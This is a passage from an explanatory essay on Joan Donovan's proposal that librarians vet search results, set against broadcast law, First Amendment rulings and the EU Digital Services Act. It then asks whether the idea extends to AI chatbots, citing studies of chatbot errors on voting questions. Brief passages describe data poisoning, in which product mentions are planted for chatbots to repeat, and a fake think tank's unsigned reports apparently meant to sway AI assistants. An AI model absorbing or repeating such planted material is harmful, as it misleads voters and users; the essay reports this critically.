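Donovan's model was broadcasting. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants one if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In return, stations must identify sponsors, give rival candidates equal opportunities to use their airtime, and publish a quarterly list of programmes that dealt with local issues. Television stations must also carry educational programmes for children.

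Hardly any broadcast law concerns accuracy. The FCC's hoax rule applies only when a station knowingly broadcasts false information about a crime or catastrophe and causes substantial public harm that it could have foreseen. Stations may not censor a candidate's advertisement even if it is false. Broadcast law is therefore a better model for requiring platforms to cover local affairs than for requiring that the coverage be accurate.

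Broadcast regulation doesn't depend on reaching 50,000 people. A radio station with 500 listeners needs a licence and a newspaper with a million readers doesn't, because the station uses a frequency that nobody else nearby can use at the same time. The Supreme Court relied on this scarcity of frequencies in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), when it upheld the fairness doctrine, a rule that stations must air contrasting views, which the FCC abandoned in 1987. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the court refused to let Florida make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it found no comparable scarcity on the internet.

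A defender of Donovan could point out that attention is now scarce and that only a few results fit at the top of a screen, but attention and space were also limited on the front page of the Miami Herald.

### Ranking as speech

The most serious legal obstacle is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas and Florida had passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely because Republicans there believed the companies suppressed conservatives. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not considered the laws' full scope. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated a feed that a platform compiles under its own content standards as the platform's expression, much like an editor's choice of articles. A state may not override those choices to get its preferred balance of views.

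The court left open how the First Amendment applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour and ignores content standards. Donovan complains about a feed close to this one, but the companies described a different one to the Senate, where YouTube said that authoritativeness could override engagement. So the more a company curates in the way she would like, the stronger its constitutional defence against government rules on how it curates.

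Sasse reminded his colleagues at the hearing that the First Amendment binds Congress and that the platforms are private companies. The practical worry is that someone has to decide what counts as accurate, and an official who can punish companies for inaccuracy has power over what everyone reads. In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr invoked stations' duty to serve the public interest when he suggested that those carrying Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show could face consequences over a monologue about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back the following week. A similar duty on newsfeeds would give the same office influence over far more speech.

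Donovan's supporters have two reasonable replies. The first is to regulate process. A law could require companies to keep records, admit auditors and explain how they rank things, without telling them what to rank first. Even this carries some legal risk in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as misinformation, because the state was forcing them to speak on contested subjects. An audit that counts recommendations would probably fare better in court than one that requires a company to define misinformation.

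The other reply is that the law can make platforms feature a certain kind of source instead of judging each post. Congress already requires cable operators to carry local broadcast stations. The Supreme Court upheld that rule by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), partly because Congress wanted to keep local stations in business regardless of what they broadcast. Britain's Media Act 2024 requires smart-TV platforms to make public service broadcasters' apps easy to find.

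A rule that reserved space for local newsrooms, whatever their politics, would have a better chance in court than a rule that favoured accurate ones, though *Moody* makes even that doubtful. The safest rule would require only that platforms link to the local election office when someone searches for how to vote. Librarians could maintain the links.

### The European version

The European Union has gone furthest in imposing procedural duties on platforms. Its Digital Services Act sets special rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the European Commission enforces them. Donovan's threshold is also based on reach, but it applies to individual posts rather than whole services. The companies must assess the risks their systems pose to, for example, elections and public health, take reasonable steps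 to reduce those risks, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The law does not require them to show people accurate information.

Enforcement started slowly. The first decision against a company came in December 2025, when the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Enforcement increased greatly in 2026, but most of it concerned other harms. In July the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook broke the rules through features that encourage addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. In November it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over the "rabbit hole effect" of its feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). At the end of that month the Commission accepted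 Meta's promises to make illegal content easier to report and moderation decisions easier to challenge.

The most recent case is closer to Donovan's concerns. On 3 December, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission said Meta had barely reduced the risk over four annual assessments. It wants Meta to verify advertisers and train its human reviewers properly. If it confirms the finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can do this without ruling on anyone's opinions, because fraud is already illegal.

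In 2024 the European Commission issued election guidelines recommending that large platforms direct people to official information about how and where to vote. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that doesn't follow them must show the Commission that its own measures work equally well.

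## Does the proposal carry over to AI-generated information?

Donovan wrote her proposal for search results and newsfeeds, two years before ChatGPT was released. A voter who wants to know when ballots are due may now ask a chatbot or read the AI summary above Google's links. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

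### What Donovan has said about AI

In October 2023, Donovan spoke to a group of journalists on fellowships at Harvard, and Nieman Reports (2024) published excerpts. She mostly dismissed the idea that AI could help reporters combat disinformation. She said that truth was "a human process", while AI made common sentences by predicting the next word. But she hoped AI could help build search engines that "bring timely, accurate local knowledge to the forefront", which is almost exactly what TALK stands for. She imagined a bot that scanned Facebook groups by location and picked out remarks worth following up with an interview, such as a resident's account of a city council meeting about a new mall.

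In the same answer she called AI "such a feeble technology", because people who used it in newsrooms had told her they spent more time correcting it than it saved them. Her criticism was of 2023 models and is now badly outdated.

Donovan spoke further about AI in May 2024, mostly about fakes, on the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence in Journalism* (2024). She expected banal fakes to do more harm than spectacular ones, and mentioned a picture of Katy Perry in a gown at a gala and pictures of Donald Trump with Black men in which he had only three fingers. She told local reporters to find out where an image had first appeared.

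Two of her remarks came closer to librarians' work. She advised journalists to build an "expert system", an AI tool that searches only the notes and documents they have collected on a subject. With such a tool, a lawyer who searched 10,000 documents for "riot" might also get matches for "insurrection" and "uprising". She also warned of "data poisoning", in which people plant product mentions on Reddit and Wikipedia so that chatbots will repeat them.

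*A peek inside the world of Joan Donovan* (Gibbons and Buckser) reports a 2024 interview with Boston University students in which Donovan said "You have a right to the truth" and that people should hold platforms to account for the information they serve. She also talked about AI-generated pictures of children in Gaza and about getting libraries and journalism back into "a public service mindset", but she did not connect these points. The Critical Internet Studies Institute published a briefing in September 2026 on the movement against data centres, but it is not about the answers AI gives.

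Donovan has linked AI to timely, accurate local knowledge in her own words only once, and briefly. She does not ask AI companies to hire librarians, or lawmakers to put public-interest obligations on chatbots, in any of these statements. Her 2020 proposal might still suit AI companies and chatbots, but applying it to them would extend what she proposed.

### From ten links to one answer

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, and the reader chooses among them. A chatbot writes the answer itself and can draw facts from two sources. The first is training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text and retains many of the facts in it, usually without a record of which page each came from. The second is retrieval, in which the system searches the web after the user asks a question and passes the results to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

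According to CNN Newsource's *News in the Age of AI Search* (2026), a guide for local newsrooms, the commercial result is that people can get the answer without visiting the publisher. They also lose a way of judging it. On a results page, a voter can at least see that the first link leads to the county election office and the second to somebody's blog, but a chatbot may blend the two into one confidently worded paragraph. The Columbia Journalism Review describes work by a researcher, Hagar, who found that models could not really assess how expert or credible their sources were.

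Donovan wanted somebody to vet the first three to five search results. Chatbots with web search often still use a ranked list of results, but the model reads it rather than the user. Librarians who curated that list would have more influence than if they curated a results page, and their choices would be harder to see, because a sceptical reader could no longer scroll past the vetted results.

### How often are the answers wrong?

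In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, was putting voters' questions to seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results for NPR the day before the midterms. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, 5.9% of answers had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

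The chatbots' error rates varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

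Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had found those answers similar to ones from Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot answers election questions. OpenAI objected to a separate experiment, in which NPR got four of five chatbots to list candidates for a voter after they had first declined to recommend any. The company said most people don't use ChatGPT that way.

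An earlier study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), tested six chatbots in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The researchers asked 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 12% were outdated or false, and most of the rest were correct but left out something a voter needed. Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

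ChatGPT got 89% right and Claude 64%, which is close to the October results, although de la Fuente and colleagues also counted incomplete answers as failures. They asked each question only once and chose states where rules had changed or elections had been controversial, so the national error rate may be lower. Answers in Spanish were much worse, with only 55% accurate and complete. This suggests that answers may also be poor in the many languages that these companies probably test less.

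The researchers also asked five leading questions per state, built on false or misleading claims about matters such as noncitizen voting and rigged machines. All six chatbots refuted most of these claims, and none affirmed more than 4% of them in English. This is a problem for Donovan's sketch, in which librarians would start with 20 persistent disinformation trends, because chatbots already handle well-known falsehoods fairly well. They do worse on a particular state's requirements, where a mistake can deprive someone of a vote even when nobody has lied.

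Results on other political questions are no better. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In Scotland, according to Anchor Change, the think tank Demos asked chatbots about three real constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, including wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed identification. None of these figures measures how often the same voters would have found wrong answers by searching for themselves.

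### Where could librarians intervene?

Training data is the least promising place for librarians to work. If a model learned from ten trillion words, a plausible amount, 10,000 librarians reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all. Election deadlines would also have changed by then. In the June study, a fifth of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek relied on information from past elections.

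Librarians could still help keep known junk out. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm hired by Israel's government set up a fake American think tank. The think tank published more than 100 unsigned reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A cataloguer who noticed that the reports had no author would have had good reason to exclude them.

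Retrieval is much better suited to the work. A librarian's list of sources for each county, the core of the plan for search, would need hardly any changes. The company would tell its system to read the listed pages first when somebody asks about voting there. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide along these lines, which answered from the nonpartisan election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used it rated it accurate and unbiased and said they were more likely to vote. (Their ratings show that they trusted the guide. Whether it deserved their trust is a separate question.)

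A chatbot may also cope better than a search engine with the odd phrases that lead people to bad pages. A language model can recognise that two different words, such as "riot" and "insurrection" in Donovan's example, refer to the same subject, so it could connect a rumour's vocabulary to the reliable page. But a chatbot can cite good sources and still give an incomplete answer, as happened in the June study, where government sites dominated the citations for ordinary questions. De la Fuente and colleagues told election officials to keep their pages current and make sure that AI companies' crawlers could read them.

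Citations let readers check a chatbot's answer if they choose to. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 chatbot answers from autumn 2025 and winter 2026 and found that less than half directed voters to their state's official election website. A company could require that link in every answer about voting, and a librarian could check that the page supports the answer. More links alone might not help, since de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between what chatbots cited and whether they were right.

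Librarians would probably be most useful in testing chatbots, because testers need to know the right answer before they can mark a chatbot wrong. For the June study, researchers wrote out the correct answers to all 150 ordinary questions, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law, and checked them against official sources. Extending that to 3,000 counties would require 45,000 answers, or 90 for each of 500 librarians. The work would be tedious but well within their abilities, and outsiders could publish the scores without a company's permission.

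Companies seem to respond to tests, or at least to improve between them. CyberScoop reports that both models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But an error rate isn't enough, because a list that leaves out a candidate may contain no false statements. The same article reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time.

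Corrections are the hardest part of the proposal to apply to AI-generated information. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Fact-checkers can put a note under a public post, but a chatbot gives its answer to one person in private, and the next person to ask may get a different one. A librarian could remove the bad source from the chatbot's list of sources within the hour, but only the company could tell people who had already read the answer that it was wrong.

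### A chatbot that went to the meetings

All of this assumes that a chatbot can retrieve a reliable page, but for many local questions nobody has written one.

*Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, describes one way to fill the gap. The Documenters programme, which began in Chicago and has spread to more than 30 cities, pays residents to take notes at local government meetings. The author gave ChatGPT the notes from 100 meetings in Cleveland over three months of 2024 and told it to use only those notes and to cite the meeting and date behind each answer. The author then asked both this version and ordinary ChatGPT how to get more time to fix a building code violation.

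Ordinary ChatGPT explained the formal procedure. The version with the residents' notes also explained that the board often turned down people who missed their hearing, and it advised anyone who couldn't come to tell the board beforehand and reschedule. A homeowner who followed only the formal procedure might have missed the hearing because of work and lost the appeal. The version with the notes also suggested asking about financial help, which had come up repeatedly at the meetings.

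This is one question in one city, and the author calls the results "preliminary and anecdotal". Nobody interviewed Cleveland officials to check the advice. Still, it is the closest thing to a working example of what Donovan hoped for in 2023. It also improves on her bot in one respect, because Documenters sends somebody to the meeting, while the bot would have depended on what people posted on Facebook.

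### Could the models do the curating?

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, would reject chatbots as a starting point for providing information. In May 2024, after Google's AI summaries had produced some famously silly answers, she wrote that using chatbots to find information breaks the relationship between author and reader. In *Information Access as a Public Good*, Bender (2024) argues for more support for libraries and for learning from how librarians work. By "public good" she means something communities provide and govern together, which is a looser sense than economists use. She objects when companies say they are "democratizing" information, because democracy means "shared governance, not just broad access". By that standard, an AI company that hired librarians would improve its product but would not democratize information, because the company would still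 be in charge.

David Lankes, a professor of librarianship at the University of Texas, is more willing to work with the industry. In UT Austin iSchool's *The Humans in the Loop* (2026), he says AI developers need librarians to join their design discussions and talk about trustworthiness and reducing harm. He also wants librarians to look after the quality and provenance of the data, and to help the public learn when to trust an AI system. This is close to the job Donovan described in 2020, applied to AI, though Lankes does not say whether companies should hire librarians, or how many.

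Both positions face the objection that AI may soon do this work better than librarians would, or at least more cheaply. A capable model could read every county election page in the country each morning and report what had changed, for far less than the salaries of 500 librarians. The best chatbot in the June study was already right and complete nine times out of ten, in the version people get free. And chatbots can inform people about politics. In the research behind the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, people in Britain who discussed political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. (Those were national issues, on which there is far more to read than on a county's ballot rules.)

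The objection is a strong argument against hiring as many as 10,000 librarians. Under the original plan, they would have spent most of their hours collecting pages, matching them to search terms and checking them for changes, and a company would now be foolish to pay people to do all of that by hand.

The objection is weaker as an argument against having librarians at all. A model can apply a rule such as "prefer the election office to a campaign website", but someone has to adopt the rule and defend it to people who dislike the results. Sources also conflict. If a court changes a deadline on Friday and the county hasn't updated its page, the system needs either a good policy or a person who will phone the county. The Talarico video suggests that companies can't yet leave such judgements to their products.

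Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes. A company can blame the author of a page when its search engine sends a voter there and the date is wrong, but it has less of an excuse when its own chatbot writes the date. A named team with a public list of sources and a log of corrections would give the voter somewhere to complain. Such a log would also have made it easier to settle the dispute over how the nonprofit tested Claude. The team could use AI for nearly all its reading.

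Some information still has to be checked in person. In New Jersey, a Documenters manager went to a county commissioners' meeting listed online and found the doors locked, with no sign directing people elsewhere. A chatbot that accurately repeated the county's listing would have sent people to the same place.
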